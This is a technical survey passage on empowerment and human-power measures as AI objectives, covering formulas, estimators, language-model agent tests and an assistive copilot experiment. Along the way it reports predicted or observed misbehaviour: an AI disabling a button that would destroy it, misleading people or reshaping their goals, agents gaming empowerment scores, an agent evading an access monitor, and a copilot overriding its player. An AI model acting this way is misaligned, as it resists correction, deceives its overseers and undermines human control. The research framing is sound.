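The Agency Challenge essay proposes a similar average, with two differences. It weights each utility function $U$ by the probability $p(U)$ that people will eventually choose it, and it assumes that they pursue it as well as they really can:

$$\sum_U p(U)\; \mathbb{E}\big[U \mid \text{people aim for } U\big].$$

Different arrangements of sand add nothing if nobody is likely to care about them, nor do new ways to suffer if nobody is likely to choose them. The cube and the stars add little because people who aimed for a particular result would fail to get it. A result close to the intended one still counts partially if the utility function gives it some value.

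This is also the first of these measures that can give the power switch a suitable weight. Suppose there is a 1% chance that people will need a blackout, perhaps to stop a fire from spreading, and that the blackout would be worth 1,000 units of utility if they did. The switch then adds 10 units of expected utility. A switch for a desk lamp would add far less, although both offer one bit of control.

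Maximising this quantity is different from maximising the average of the utility functions. Suppose people will want either A or B, with equal probability. Getting the right one is worth 1, getting the wrong one is worth 0, and a compromise is worth 0.6 either way. An AI that maximised average utility would choose the compromise at once. But if people will soon learn which they want, keeping both A and B available is better, because they can then choose the one worth 1. The compromise is best only if they will never learn.

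The economist David Kreps proved in 1979 that a preference for flexibility can always take this form. He assumed that a person never prefers a menu to a larger one that contains it. He also assumed that if adding some items to a menu brings no benefit, adding them after the menu has grown brings none either. Anyone whose preferences meet these conditions chooses as if they were unsure of their future tastes and valued a menu $M$ at

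$$V(M) = \sum_s \max_{x \in M} u(x,s),$$

where $u(x,s)$ is the value of item $x$ if their taste turns out to be $s$. An item that is no possible taste's favourite adds nothing, which deals with the million ways to suffer. But the theorem doesn't tell designers which probabilities to use. A person's choices between menus cannot separate how likely a taste is from how strongly they would feel about it.

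The essay illustrates its proposal with a version of Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a player pushes boxes and can easily get one stuck. Each box has to go to a target of its own colour, but the game hides the colour of some boxes for the first two steps. In the run the essay shows, a small trained agent waits to push such a box until it knows the colour.

A second puzzle, which the essay's author played by hand, compares the proposal with counting options. A helper with five steps left can push a box into a large room or a corridor. The human can then move the box to 8 places in the room, but only 2 or 3 in the corridor. Both targets are in the corridor, and a box in the room can never get there. Counting places favours the room, whereas expected success favours the corridor because $p$ already contains the information that people want boxes on targets.

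### Counting the goals a person can attain

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, proposed a measure that needs a list of possible goals but no probabilities for them. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* later derived the measure from axioms and named it individual power.

A goal $g$ is a set of states in which a person $h$ would have what they wanted. Their capability $C_h(s,g)$ is 1 if the goal already holds and 0 if they cannot reach it. Otherwise, it is the average capability at the next step, multiplied by a discount factor. If someone is certain to reach a goal in three steps and the discount factor is 0.99, their capability is about 0.97. The calculation uses a model of how the person would behave if they had that goal. Individual power combines the capabilities:

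$$I_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g} C_h(s,g)^{\zeta}, \qquad \zeta > 1.$$

The axioms determine most of this formula. Individual power must not depend on what the goals are called, and it must rise when any capability rises. If a capability has the same value in two situations, changing that shared value must not affect which situation ranks higher. These conditions lead to a sum with one term for each goal. Adding an unreachable goal must make no difference, so its term must be zero. If the same delay reduces every capability by the same factor, the ranking must stay the same, which leads to terms that are powers of $C$.

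Under another axiom, which favors reliability, it is better to make the more attainable of two goals even more attainable at the expense of the other. This requires an exponent above 1. Finally, if a person takes part in two unconnected activities, their overall power must be the sum of their power in each. The capabilities multiply in that case, so the formula needs a logarithm. Capability itself has a weaker foundation, because its axioms allow many formulas. The paper uses discounted probability because it is the simplest.

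Heitzig and Potham favour an exponent of 2. If a person can attain any of four goals for certain, the sum is 4 and their power is 2 bits. If they can attain each goal only half the time, the sum is $4 \times 0.5^2 = 1$ and their power is 0, whereas an exponent of 1 would give them 1 bit. If chance selects one of the four goals whatever they do, each has a probability of 1/4 and their power is −2 bits. An exponent of 2 therefore puts complete control and pure chance equally far from zero, which is one reason for choosing it.

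(These figures leave out any goal that already holds. The 2026 version requires every state to belong to at least one goal, so there is always one that does, and power never falls below zero.)

Individual power gives sensible results for the cube and the stars. Suppose every position of the cube is a goal. Someone who turns it at random has almost no chance of reaching any particular position other than the one it is already in. That one goal gives them about 0 bits of power. Learning to restore the solved position adds a second goal and raises their power to 1 bit. For the stars, the 1,024 goals have a probability of 1/1,024 each, and together they add only about 0.001 to the sum.

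The measure does less well with sand and suffering. Every state has to belong to some goal, so designers cannot leave these states out. Counting each of the million ways to suffer as a separate goal raises the power of someone with four rooms from 2 bits to 19.9, while grouping them all into a single goal raises it to only 2.32 bits. The axioms allow either division, so the result depends on how designers divide the world into goals.

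The power switch still adds only one bit, because it lets the person choose between "on" and "off" and the formula doesn't include the size of the consequences. To account for the consequences, the AI has to consider the people in the houses.

### Adding up the power of different people

For a group of people, Heitzig and Potham's measure is

$$P(s) = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h(s)}.$$

People with little power contribute most to the sum, and someone with unlimited power contributes nothing. The parameter $\xi$ sets how much extra weight the least powerful get. With $\xi = 1$, the earlier trade that took one person from 2 bits to 5 and another from 3 bits to 1 lowers $P$ from 1.42 to 0.91, so the AI would reject it.

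Suppose each of the million homes has one occupant, who has 3 bits of power and would have 2 bits in a blackout. Cutting off electricity to one home lowers $P$ by about 0.0000014 bits, and cutting it off to all of them lowers $P$ by 1 bit. The full blackout therefore lowers $P$ about 700,000 times as much as cutting off one home, although the switch is worth only one bit to the person who controls it.

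Heitzig and Potham pay particular attention to a person's last bit, the choice between two goals. With $\xi = 1$, if two people have 1 bit each, no gain to one can make up for reducing the other to 0. This protection is weaker in larger groups. If three people have 1 bit each, $P$ rises when the AI takes the last bit from one and raises the other two to 3 bits. To protect one person's last bit from any gain to $k$ others who also start with 1 bit, $\xi$ must be at least $\log_2(k+1)$, which is about 20 for a million others.

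The full objective is also averse, in the same way, to inequality over time and to uncertainty. The AI then favours actions with higher long-term scores but doesn't always choose the highest, in case the measure leaves out something important.

From this objective, Heitzig and Potham predict how an AI would behave. One result concerns how many options it would offer. Suppose a person is $e^{\beta}$ times as likely to choose the option they want as any particular other one. The best number of options is then

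$$k \approx \frac{e^{\beta}-1}{\zeta-1}.$$

With $\beta = 3$ and $\zeta = 2$, that is about 19 options. The person would pick the right one 53% of the time and have 2.4 bits of power. With 100 options, they would pick the right one 17% of the time and have 1.5 bits of power, while channel capacity would rise from 4.2 bits to 6.6.

The AI would ask people to confirm some orders. Suppose a person makes a mistake 10% of the time, each step of delay has a discount factor of 0.99, and the AI starts over if the confirmation doesn't match the order. The person's capability is 0.89 if the AI obeys at once, 0.964 if it asks once and 0.958 if it asks twice, so it should ask once. The AI would also make binding commitments about how it will respond, because people can plan better when they know what to expect.

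Other predictions are less welcome. Although the AI would usually keep a pause button working, it would disable a button that destroyed it permanently. It might also mislead people about one another's behaviour if accurate beliefs would make them less able to reach their goals.

Most of these predictions are about toy models with one person, and some have no formal analysis. Heitzig and Potham have also trained an agent in a small grid world where a locked door blocked a simulated person's way and every open cell was a possible goal. In all five training runs, the agent fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved aside. This is encouraging, but the grid had no irrelevant options, so an agent trained to maximise channel capacity might have done the same.

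### How attainment, goals and influence are related

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge*, by Jaime Ruiz-Serra, Tomáš Gavenčiak and Jobst Heitzig, connects individual power to empowerment. It uses a quantity between the two, goal revelation, which is how many bits an observer learns about a person's goal $G$ by watching what happens. If $\xi$ now stands for the path of states that follows, the main theorem is

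$$B(s) \;\le\; I(G;\xi) \;\le\; I(A \to \xi) \;\le\; \mathfrak{E}(s).$$

The lower limit $B(s)$ comes from individual power. If a person usually attains whatever goal they have, an observer can guess the goal from the result. A standard theorem, Fano's inequality, converts a low rate of wrong guesses into a minimum amount of information. For $N$ equally likely goals that cannot hold together,

$$B = \log_2 N - h_2(e) - e \log_2(N-1), \qquad e = 1 - \frac{2^{I_h}}{N},$$

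where $h_2(e)$ is the uncertainty in bits about an event with probability $e$. If guessing at random would do better than an error rate of $e$, $B$ is zero. With two goals, each attainable 90% of the time, and an exponent of 1, $e$ is 0.1 and $B$ is 0.53 bits.

A goal can affect the world only through the person's actions, so the path cannot contain more information about the goal than it receives from the actions. That amount, $I(A \to \xi)$, cannot exceed closed-loop empowerment, which is its maximum over all ways of acting.

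So high individual power guarantees a certain amount of empowerment, but high empowerment doesn't guarantee any individual power. A counterexample makes the case of the sand precise. A person has four goals and three steps, and an AI can set up their surroundings in one of two ways. In the first, the person can flip one of seven switches or none at each step, which gives $8^3 = 512$ possible paths, but every route to a goal is blocked. In the second, the switches are frozen, but the person can reach any one of the four goals at any of the three steps, or none at all, which gives $4 \times 3 + 1 = 13$ paths.

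| What responds to the person | Empowerment | Goal revelation | Goals attainable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven switches | 9 bits | 0 bits | None |
| Routes to the goals | 3.70 bits | 2 bits | All four |

An AI that maximised the person's empowerment would give them the switches. Adding switches or steps makes the gap as large as you like.

Another counterexample is an interface that lets a person pursue either of two goals. It works 90% of the time and otherwise fails in a way that looks the same for both goals, so the path reveals 0.9 bits about the person's goal. If someone swaps the wires so that pursuing either goal leads to the other, the path still reveals 0.9 bits, but the person never gets what they want. Channel capacity also stays the same, for the same reason that a lamp switch still has a capacity of one bit when it always does the opposite of what the person intends.

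The example assumes that the person keeps acting as before. Someone who noticed the swap could regain control by pressing the opposite button, so the harm lasts only until they understand the change. That may take a minute with two buttons, but it could take much longer with a complicated interface that an AI keeps rearranging.

Both examples are deliberately extreme, so the paper also compares the measures in 1,000 random environments of 50 states each. From each state, eight actions led to five outcomes with random probabilities, and every outcome was a goal. Empowerment averaged 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 and the lower limit from individual power 0.274. The state with the most empowerment also had the most goal revelation in 57.8% of environments. The state with the most goal revelation also had the highest lower limit in 41.8%.

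Choosing states at random would produce agreement only 2% of the time, so the measures are clearly related. But these environments favour agreement because they contain no irrelevant outcomes and no crossed wires. Agreement between the rankings also fell as the number of actions and outcomes grew. Real environments offer people far more of both, and most of the details people could change have nothing to do with their goals.

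### What goal-based measures have to assume

Anyone who uses a goal-based measure has to supply the goals. The appendix to *A Fair Objective* acknowledges that a list can distort the result if it divides some goals more finely than others. It suggests making every possible state a goal instead, so that designers don't have to write a separate list. But then each of the 1,048,576 arrangements of sand is a goal again, unless the AI's world model ignores individual grains. The model's level of detail therefore determines which differences matter.

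The measure also needs a model of the person, and an error in that model can do harm. In the menu example, the person was about 20 times as likely to choose the option they wanted as any other. If the AI's model put the figure at about 148, which corresponds to $\beta = 5$, the AI would offer 147 options, and the person would choose the one they wanted about 12% of the time. An AI that learned its model while trying to raise people's power might also come to believe whatever made their power look high. Heitzig and Potham call this "wishful thinking" and want independent researchers to try to make the whole system fail.

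Records of what people achieve offer a partial check. The goal revelation paper derives another lower limit from just two figures: how often people attain the goal they are pursuing, and how many goals a typical session satisfies, intended or not. If there are four possible goals and a session satisfies one on average, the limit is 1.37 bits when people attain the goal they are pursuing 90% of the time, and 0.08 bits when they attain it 40% of the time. The paper recommends using the limit only for monitoring, because rewarding a system for its score would corrupt the measurement. A designer who used it as the empowerment term in a mixed objective would give the AI another signal to seize.

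An AI can raise a person's expected success, but not their individual power, by manipulating their goals. Suppose a person can attain goal A 90% of the time and goal B 30% of the time, and is equally likely to choose either. Their expected success is 0.6. An AI that persuaded them to want A would raise it to 0.9 without improving their situation. Individual power would not change, because it counts both goals whichever one the person holds. This is an advantage of ignoring what people want, but ignoring it is also why the measure has difficulty with sand and suffering. *A Fair Objective* suggests a compromise in which the AI gradually learns which goals are likely and gives them more weight. This would make irrelevant options count for less, but it would also restore the incentive to persuade people to want A.

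The Agency Challenge essay suggests limiting how fast the probabilities can change to a certain number of bits per year. Persuading someone who was evenly divided between A and B to be certain of A would use up one bit. The limit would also apply to a person who changed their mind for good reasons, so the AI would keep preparing for goals they had already given up.

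## Whether empowerment can be estimated outside small worlds

An empowerment term assigns a number to every state the agent considers. A computer can calculate that number exactly on a small grid, but designers have to use estimates in larger worlds. An agent that maximises an estimate may find ways to raise it without gaining any influence.

### The exact calculation

The standard way to calculate channel capacity is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which dates from 1972. Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, explain how to apply it to empowerment. The algorithm needs the probability of each outcome $s'$ after each action sequence $a$. It then works as follows:

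1. Give every sequence the same probability.
2. Calculate how likely each outcome is overall, $p(s')$, if the agent chooses sequences with those probabilities.
3. For each sequence, measure how far its own outcomes differ from the overall pattern:
$$d(a) = \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid a)\, \log_2 \frac{p(s' \mid a)}{p(s')}.$$
4. Multiply each sequence's probability by $2^{d(a)}$, then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
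5. Repeat from step 2 until the average of $d(a)$ stops changing. That average is the empowerment in bits.

In an example from Jung and colleagues, an agent has 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one state and the last leads to another. With equal probabilities, the average of $d(a)$ is 0.08 bits. The last action has a $d$ of 6.64 bits, so step 4 multiplies its probability by 100. After rescaling, it has half the total probability and the other 99 actions share the rest. The average is now 1 bit, which is correct for two outcomes, and further rounds change nothing. Noisy worlds usually take more rounds.

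It would take less computation to stop at equal probabilities, as Yang and colleagues did when they assumed that the user moved at random. But the error can be large. In another of Jung and colleagues' examples, the agent can reliably bring about two different results, but most long sequences lead into a trap. Over five steps, equal probabilities give 0.19 bits and the full algorithm gives 1 bit.

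The algorithm is hard to run because the number of action sequences grows so quickly with their length. With five actions available at each step, there are 9,765,625 sequences of ten steps and about 95 trillion of 20 steps. When states are continuous, the version by Jung and colleagues compares every sequence with every other, so even ten steps require about 95 trillion comparisons per round. The number of possible outcomes also grows quickly. A black-and-white image of 20 by 20 pixels has $2^{400}$ possible forms, or about $10^{120}$.

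### Sampling and linear approximations

In a deterministic world, designers can skip the algorithm and count the states the agent can reach. Ten steps on open floor lead to only 221 cells, although there are millions of possible sequences. But once the agent can move objects, there may be too many states to count. In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) use sparse sampling, which tries only some of the sequences and counts the different results. They applied it to agents that could rebuild a block world inspired by Minecraft. The method is much faster, but it makes the agent's decisions partly random. They found this randomness helpful in some cases.

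Such a count can be too low but never too high. To reach the cell ten steps to the right, the agent needs one particular sequence out of 9,765,625, so 1,000 random sequences have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of including it. They also cannot produce more than 1,000 different results, which limits the estimate to about 10 bits. In Cannell's example, where certain keystrokes would unlock a fortune, random typing would miss them. This is an advantage if the agent doesn't know the keystrokes, but a drawback if it does.

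Robots and other physical systems have continuous states, which creates another problem. Without noise, every action leads to a slightly different state, so empowerment is always at its maximum. Jung and colleagues add a little noise, which sets how different two results must be to count as separate. The score then depends partly on how much noise the designers choose.

Salge, Glackin and Polani, in *Approximation of Empowerment in the Continuous Domain*, assume that the result changes in proportion to the action, with Gaussian (bell-curve) noise added. This makes the calculation much faster and allows continuous actions. Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, use the same kind of approximation for agents that can exert only weak control. Empowerment is then

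$$C = \max_{\sigma_i \ge 0,\; \sum_i \sigma_i = P}\; \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \log_2(1+\rho_i\sigma_i).$$

Here $\rho_i$ measures how strongly the later state responds to small pushes in direction $i$. $P$ is the total power available for pushing, and $\sigma_i$ is the part of it that goes to direction $i$. Suppose there are two directions, with sensitivities of 4 and 1. If the total power is 0.5, the best split is to put all of it into the more sensitive direction, for 0.79 bits. If the total power is 3, the best split is 1.875 for the more sensitive direction and 1.125 for the other, for 2.09 bits.

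The formula connects empowerment to the Lyapunov exponents of a system, which measure how quickly small disturbances grow. Empowerment is high where a small push now makes a large difference later. A pole balanced upright is an example, because a slight touch decides which way it falls. This helps explain why empowerment-seeking controllers balance poles without any reward for doing so. It also suggests that such an agent would seek out other unstable systems, which could be dangerous if one were a power grid.

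Sensitivity is useful only if the agent's pushes are larger than the random ones. In their single-pendulum example, Tiomkin and colleagues add noise only to the final observation. If random disturbances also entered earlier, the system would amplify them along with the agent's pushes, as happens with the three orbiting stars.

Linear approximations also miss sudden changes. A key three steps away may open half the building, but slightly changing the agent's next movement has no effect on the door. Entering a trap, logging in to a computer and switching off a machine are sudden changes too, and an empowerment term would need to detect such changes to prevent an agent from disabling itself.

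### Predicting the action from the result

Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, avoid listing every sequence by training a neural network $q$. Given the states before and after, the network predicts which actions the agent took. Its accuracy provides a lower bound on the mutual information:

$$I(A;S') \;\ge\; H(A) + \mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 q(A \mid s,s')\big].$$

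For an agent that uses its five actions equally often on the open floor, the true value is 2.32 bits. If the network always gives the correct action a probability of 1, the bound is also 2.32 bits. With the same control by the agent, the bound falls to 1.32 bits at a probability of 0.5 and to −2 bits at 0.05, although real influence can never be negative.

Mohamed and Rezende compared their estimates of empowerment with exact values in worlds of up to 400 states. The estimates were highest in the same places as the exact values, and in a world with two rooms they explained 90% of the variation in the exact values. In larger worlds, the agents sensibly walled off flowing lava and ran from a predator. This behaviour does not show how accurate the estimates were, because the exact values required too much computation to check them against.

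Their agent calculates empowerment as if it had to choose all its actions in advance. Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016), in *Variational Intrinsic Control*, show how much this can matter in a noisy world. In one of the paper's grids, half the squares allow only sideways moves and the others only vertical ones, and a wrong move sends the agent to a trap. Moves sometimes fail, so an agent that follows a fixed plan soon loses track of which kind of square it is on. Empowerment calculated from fixed plans is highest in a narrow corridor outside the dangerous area. An agent that checks its square before each move can cross the area safely, and has far more options there.

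They also trained both kinds of agent in ordinary grids where the environment pushed them in random directions. The table shows roughly how many places each kind could reliably reach.

| World | Steps | Fixed plan | Looking before each move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open grid, 10 by 10 | 10 | 3.7 | 12.6 |
| Open grid, 10 by 10 | 20 | 4.1 | 15.1 |
| Four rooms, 15 by 15 | 15 | 3.3 | 19.0 |
| Four rooms, 25 by 25 | 25 | 4.7 | 45.9 |

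Measuring what an agent has learned to do is harder than measuring fixed plans, because the measure changes as the agent learns. Gregor and colleagues' first algorithm worked in simple grids with 30 options, but it failed with neural networks until the researchers alternated between training the agent and training the prediction network that supplied its reward. The algorithm also discouraged exploration, because the reward was low when the agent reached a new place and the prediction network had not yet learned which option led there.

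A second algorithm, which predicts individual actions, was easier to train. In one test, the agent saw images of two handwritten digits and could change which digits appeared but not the handwriting. There were 3.6 billion possible image pairs but only 100 combinations of digits. The agent's estimated empowerment corresponded to 99.5 distinct outcomes, so the method ignored nearly all the variation that the agent could not control. However, *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited* (2020) shows that this algorithm's reward is biased in noisy worlds, so training can settle on a poorer set of options.

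Mohamed and Rezende measure the results of actions by what the agent observes, as do Gregor and colleagues, who would prefer to use states of the world but leave that to later work. These methods therefore make sensor-based empowerment, the version that a delusion box can raise, practical for larger worlds.

### How much influence a million observations can establish

A separate limit comes from statistics. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, consider any method that takes $N$ observed pairs, such as actions and their results, and returns a lower bound on the mutual information. The bound must be correct at least 99% of the time, whatever process produced the pairs. They prove that, at least 96% of the time, such a method will return no more than

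$$2\ln N + 5 \text{ nats},$$

where a nat is about 1.44 bits. For a million observations, that is about 47 bits.

Suppose a million observed results are all different. There might be infinitely many possible results, but even if there were only a trillion, all equally likely, a million observations would have about a 61% chance of containing no repeats. We cannot tell the two cases apart from the data, so a method that has to be right in both cannot return much more than 40 bits, the value for a trillion equally likely results.

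Many learned estimators compare real pairs with mismatched ones and have a stricter limit of $\ln N$ nats, or about 20 bits for a million observations. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) concludes that the number of samples has to grow exponentially with the mutual information. Under the stricter limit, each extra bit doubles the number of samples needed.

A capable agent's influence can easily exceed these limits. The 1,000-token message from earlier can carry about 16,600 bits, but certifying 100 bits under the looser limit takes about 92 trillion observations. If an agent lost all but 50 of those 16,600 bits, a bound based on a million observations might not change. The bound could still reveal a complete loss of influence, because distinguishing 3 bits from none takes few observations. The limit is therefore less of a problem for noticing that an agent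 has shut itself off than for noticing that people are gradually losing most of their influence.

Designers can estimate empowerment better if they know something about the process. If they assume that 100 lamps work independently, they can test each switch a few times and add up the results to get nearly 100 bits. But if hidden wiring allows only 1,000 combinations of lamps, the true figure is about 10 bits.

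Designers can choose an agent's actions at random, so that they know the entropy of those actions, $H(A)$, without having to estimate it. Suppose they send 100 random messages of 1,000 tokens through a system that echoes its input, and all come back unchanged. They can then be 99% confident that the channel carries more than 15,800 bits per message. Large amounts of influence are thus easy to certify when the result plainly shows what the agent did. An email that changes someone's plans might matter much more, but its effects are much harder to trace back to its words. Designers who want to measure human empowerment can rarely ask people to act at random, so they usually have to rely on records of what people chose to do.

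McAllester and Stratos suggest giving up the guaranteed lower bound. They use one model to predict $X$ alone and another to predict it from $Y$, then subtract the second model's uncertainty from the first's. On artificial data with 153 bits of mutual information, this estimate came within about 3 bits of the true value, while six lower-bound methods gave between 7 and 89 bits. But the estimate can also be too high. If $X$ is the outcome and $Y$ the action, a poor model for predicting outcomes without the action makes the agent's influence look larger than it is.

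### Estimates for language-model agents

The most developed test on language models is by Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*. They wanted a measure of an agent's general ability that would not require people to write a goal and a scoring rule for every task. Their "effective empowerment" is

$$\mathcal{E}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{P(s_* \mid s_t, a_t)}{P(s_* \mid s_t)}\right],$$

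where $s_*$ is the state a random number of steps later. An action that doubles the probability of the state that follows contributes 1 bit. Like the bonus that Leibfried and colleagues used, it depends on what the agent actually does, so an agent that always takes the same action in a given state scores zero.

To estimate this, Song and colleagues convert the text of each observation and action into a list of numbers. They then train networks to tell the observation that actually followed apart from mismatched ones, with and without being given the action. The difference between the two scores shows how much the action helps identify the right observation. The process takes about four hours on one graphics processor and, for web browsing, adds about 5% to the cost of running the agents.

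The first tests of the estimator used text versions of a grid world and the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between rods. Both are small enough to calculate empowerment directly, and the estimates had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94 with the calculated values. When a language model reworded the descriptions of the grid, the estimator's typical error was 0.05 bits, compared with 0.30 bits when each wording was counted as a separate state. The results for the reworded puzzle conflict. One comparison gives a typical error of 0.13 bits, but in another the average estimate is 0.025 bits when the true average is 0.295. A language model asked to estimate empowerment directly gave values 10 to 25 times too high.

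In the small games, the estimates generally rose and fell with the agents' rewards. Removing the instruction to reason step by step lowered effective empowerment from 0.19 bits to 0.01 in the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 in the puzzle, and performance fell too.

The results are weaker in more realistic settings. On WebArena, a set of web-browsing tasks, Song and colleagues compared four models on four sites. Empowerment and reward had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.94 on three sites but no clear relationship on the fourth, an online shop. Across all 16 combinations of model and site, the correlation was 0.39, which could be due to chance with so few cases. Five simpler measures, such as the variety of pages visited, had lower correlations with reward, ranging from −0.38 to 0.16.

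Two of the failures matter for an agent that tries to maximise the score. On the Reddit tasks, Qwen2.5-32B left the test site in 41% of its runs, often for the real Reddit. Its choices affected which pages it saw, so its estimated empowerment was high even though it did poorly on the tasks. The other failure occurred on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks that require software tools. On the airline tasks, larger models had higher empowerment and higher rewards. On the retail tasks, where all the models did very badly, smaller models had higher empowerment because they invented invalid commands and received varied error messages, which worked like Cannell's echo.

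Song and colleagues also tested whether the measure could detect an agent gaining access to something. They changed an online shop's administration site so that agents had to find a username and password and log in. GPT-4o succeeded in 137 of 182 runs. The average estimate was 0.27 bits for typing valid login details and −0.09 for invalid ones. The estimator had not been set up to treat logging in as important, so a monitor of this kind might detect other gains in access that its designers had not listed. But the agents were not trying to avoid detection. An agent that was trying might gain access in small steps, or produce so many varied error messages that the login no longer stood out.

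To calculate Heitzig and Potham's measure, individual power, a program has to solve a separate planning problem for each goal, though it does not have to list every action sequence. This was manageable in their small grid, where the goals were the open cells. With 20 lamps, treating every combination of on and off as a goal would require solving over a million planning problems.

Success rates are easier to estimate by sampling than mutual information is. If a person attains a goal in 900 of 1,000 trials, the standard error is about one percentage point. Designers could also test a random sample of goals, but this would fail if only a few of a huge number of goals were attainable. They would still need a good model of how people behave, or a great many trials with real people.

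### What happens when an agent maximises the estimate

An estimator that is accurate on average can overestimate empowerment when an agent searches for high scores. Suppose an agent compares 100 plans that would each leave it with 3 bits of empowerment, and the estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 bits. The highest estimate will average about 4.25 bits. With a million plans, it will average about 5.4 bits, and the agent would then give up reward for 2.4 bits that do not exist. A more capable planner searches more plans, so it is more likely to find large errors.

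Errors in a world model can also make an agent favour particular kinds of plan. Jung and colleagues predict several steps ahead by feeding each average prediction into the next, which ignores the accumulated uncertainty. They consider the error negligible for the three to five steps in their experiments, but it can be large over longer horizons. Suppose each step adds 1 unit of random variance and the agent's choices account for 15 units of variance in the outcome. After 15 steps, the agent has 0.5 bits of control, but counting only the last step's noise gives an estimate of 2 bits. An agent that relied on this estimate would overvalue plans with distant, unpredictable results.

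A valid lower bound prevents some of these mistakes because it cannot exceed the agent's real influence on the measured result, but it can still distort the agent's choices. Suppose one room offers 8 bits of influence, of which the prediction network can detect 2, and another offers 3 bits, of which it can detect 2.9. The agent prefers the second room. It therefore has a reason to seek effects that are easy to trace back to its actions, and the easiest to trace are copies of its own output. If the term measured human empowerment, an AI might replace a complicated situation that people could influence in many ways with a simple one where their influence was easier to measure.

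Training the estimator further on the agent's new behaviour would correct some errors, but the agent would still be drawn to signals that only repeat its own actions back to it, because it really does control those signals.

Song and colleagues suggest that developers could train language-model agents to maximise their estimate of empowerment, but warn that this could encourage agents to game it. Even without such training, the smaller models in the retail tasks raised the score by inventing invalid commands, and rewarding the score could teach them to invent more.

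## Whether an agent that values options will let them be used

An option is worth having because somebody may want to take it, but taking one usually closes others. Suppose a hall has four doors, each leading to a room and locking behind anyone who goes through. A person in the hall can be in any of five places a moment later, counting the hall itself, so they have 2.32 bits of empowerment. In any of the rooms they have none. An agent that maximised only its own empowerment would stay in the hall forever, never trapped but never getting anything done. An AI that maximised a person's empowerment would try to keep them in the hall, with the same result for them if it succeeded.

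*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), which develops a method for empowering people, notes that a family with a child has far fewer places to go on holiday, but that an assistant should not get in the way of people who want children. The paper describes this kind of conflict as perhaps the main risk of maximising empowerment.

### A copilot that hovered

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, ran into the problem in an experiment. AvE stands for Assistance via Empowerment, the method that Franzmeyer and colleagues later compared with their own. It adds the person's empowerment to whatever general reward the assistant already has, such as a reward for avoiding collisions:

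$$R(s_a,s_h) = R_{\text{original}}(s_a,s_h) + c_{\text{emp}}\,\mathfrak{E}_{\text{human}}(s_h).$$

Here $s_a$ and $s_h$ are the states of the assistant and the person, and $c_{\text{emp}}$ is the weight on empowerment.

In a first test, heavy blocks trapped a simulated person on a grid. The assistant could move the blocks but could not see where the person wanted to go. Du and colleagues compared AvE with assistants that guessed the goal from the person's movements. The table shows how often the person reached the goal in 100 trials and the average number of steps in the successful trials.

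| Assistant | Person in a corner | Person in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses between two goals, one of them right | 100%, 4.35 steps | 100%, 2.57 steps |
| Guesses between two goals, both wrong | 92%, 4.51 steps | 55%, 3.3 steps |
| Treats every cell as a possible goal | 90%, 4.35 steps | 50%, 2.27 steps |
| Maximises empowerment | 100%, 5.24 steps | 100%, 4.8 steps |

Guessing the person's goal worked best when the assistant had a short list of candidates that included the right one. Otherwise, the assistant sometimes pushed a block onto the goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no new evidence, and they stayed stuck until time ran out.

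Empowerment takes too long to compute while a person is playing a game, so Du and colleagues also tried a proxy, the variance of the positions that random actions lead to. The proxy can rank situations differently from empowerment. Someone who can reach only the points −10 and +10 has 1 bit of empowerment and a variance of 100, while someone who can reach all 21 whole numbers from −10 to +10 has 4.39 bits and a variance of about 37. Gusts of wind would also raise the variance without giving anyone more control. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the proxy assumes noise is small and the same everywhere.

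They used the proxy in Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The copilot receives the player's last 20 commands but not the location of the flags. It learns from successful landings and replaces a command only when it rates that command well below the best alternative. The program calculates the bonus by simulating ten random flights from the lander's current state.

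The first players were simulated pilots, each with a different fault. The table shows the percentage of successful landings.

| Pilot | Alone | Copilot without bonus | Copilot with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0 | 5.9 | 9.7 |
| Often repeats its last action | 11.9 | 38.4 | 37.3 |
| Often takes a wrong action | 11.6 | 8.5 | 30.7 |
| Never fires the main thruster | 0 | 2.8 | 10.8 |

Du and colleagues tried weights from 0.00001 to 10 and found that 0.001 worked best. Twenty people then played 50 games with each kind of copilot, without knowing how the two differed. They landed successfully in 33% of games with the bonus and 17% without it. They also agreed more strongly that the copilot with the bonus made parts of the task easier. They rated their control over the lander at 4.7 out of 7 with the bonus and 3.6 without it, but this difference was not significant after correction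 for the number of questions. Players' comments suggested that the copilot steadied the craft but left them less control over the sideways thrusters.

When the weight on the bonus was too high, the copilot tended to override the player and hover, because hovering could earn more than landing. Suppose, for example, that landing earns 100 points and ends the game, that the bonus in the air averages 50 per step before weighting, and that a game lasts at most 1,000 steps. At a weight of 0.001, landing after 200 steps earns 110 points and hovering to the end earns 50. At a weight of 0.01, landing after 200 steps earns 200 and hovering earns 500. Hovering earns more at any weight above 0.0025.

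The bonus also did nothing to discourage the copilot from overriding the player. It depends on where the lander could go, regardless of who is flying, so a copilot that ignored the player completely would lose none of it. A measure of the player's own influence would fall to zero in that case.

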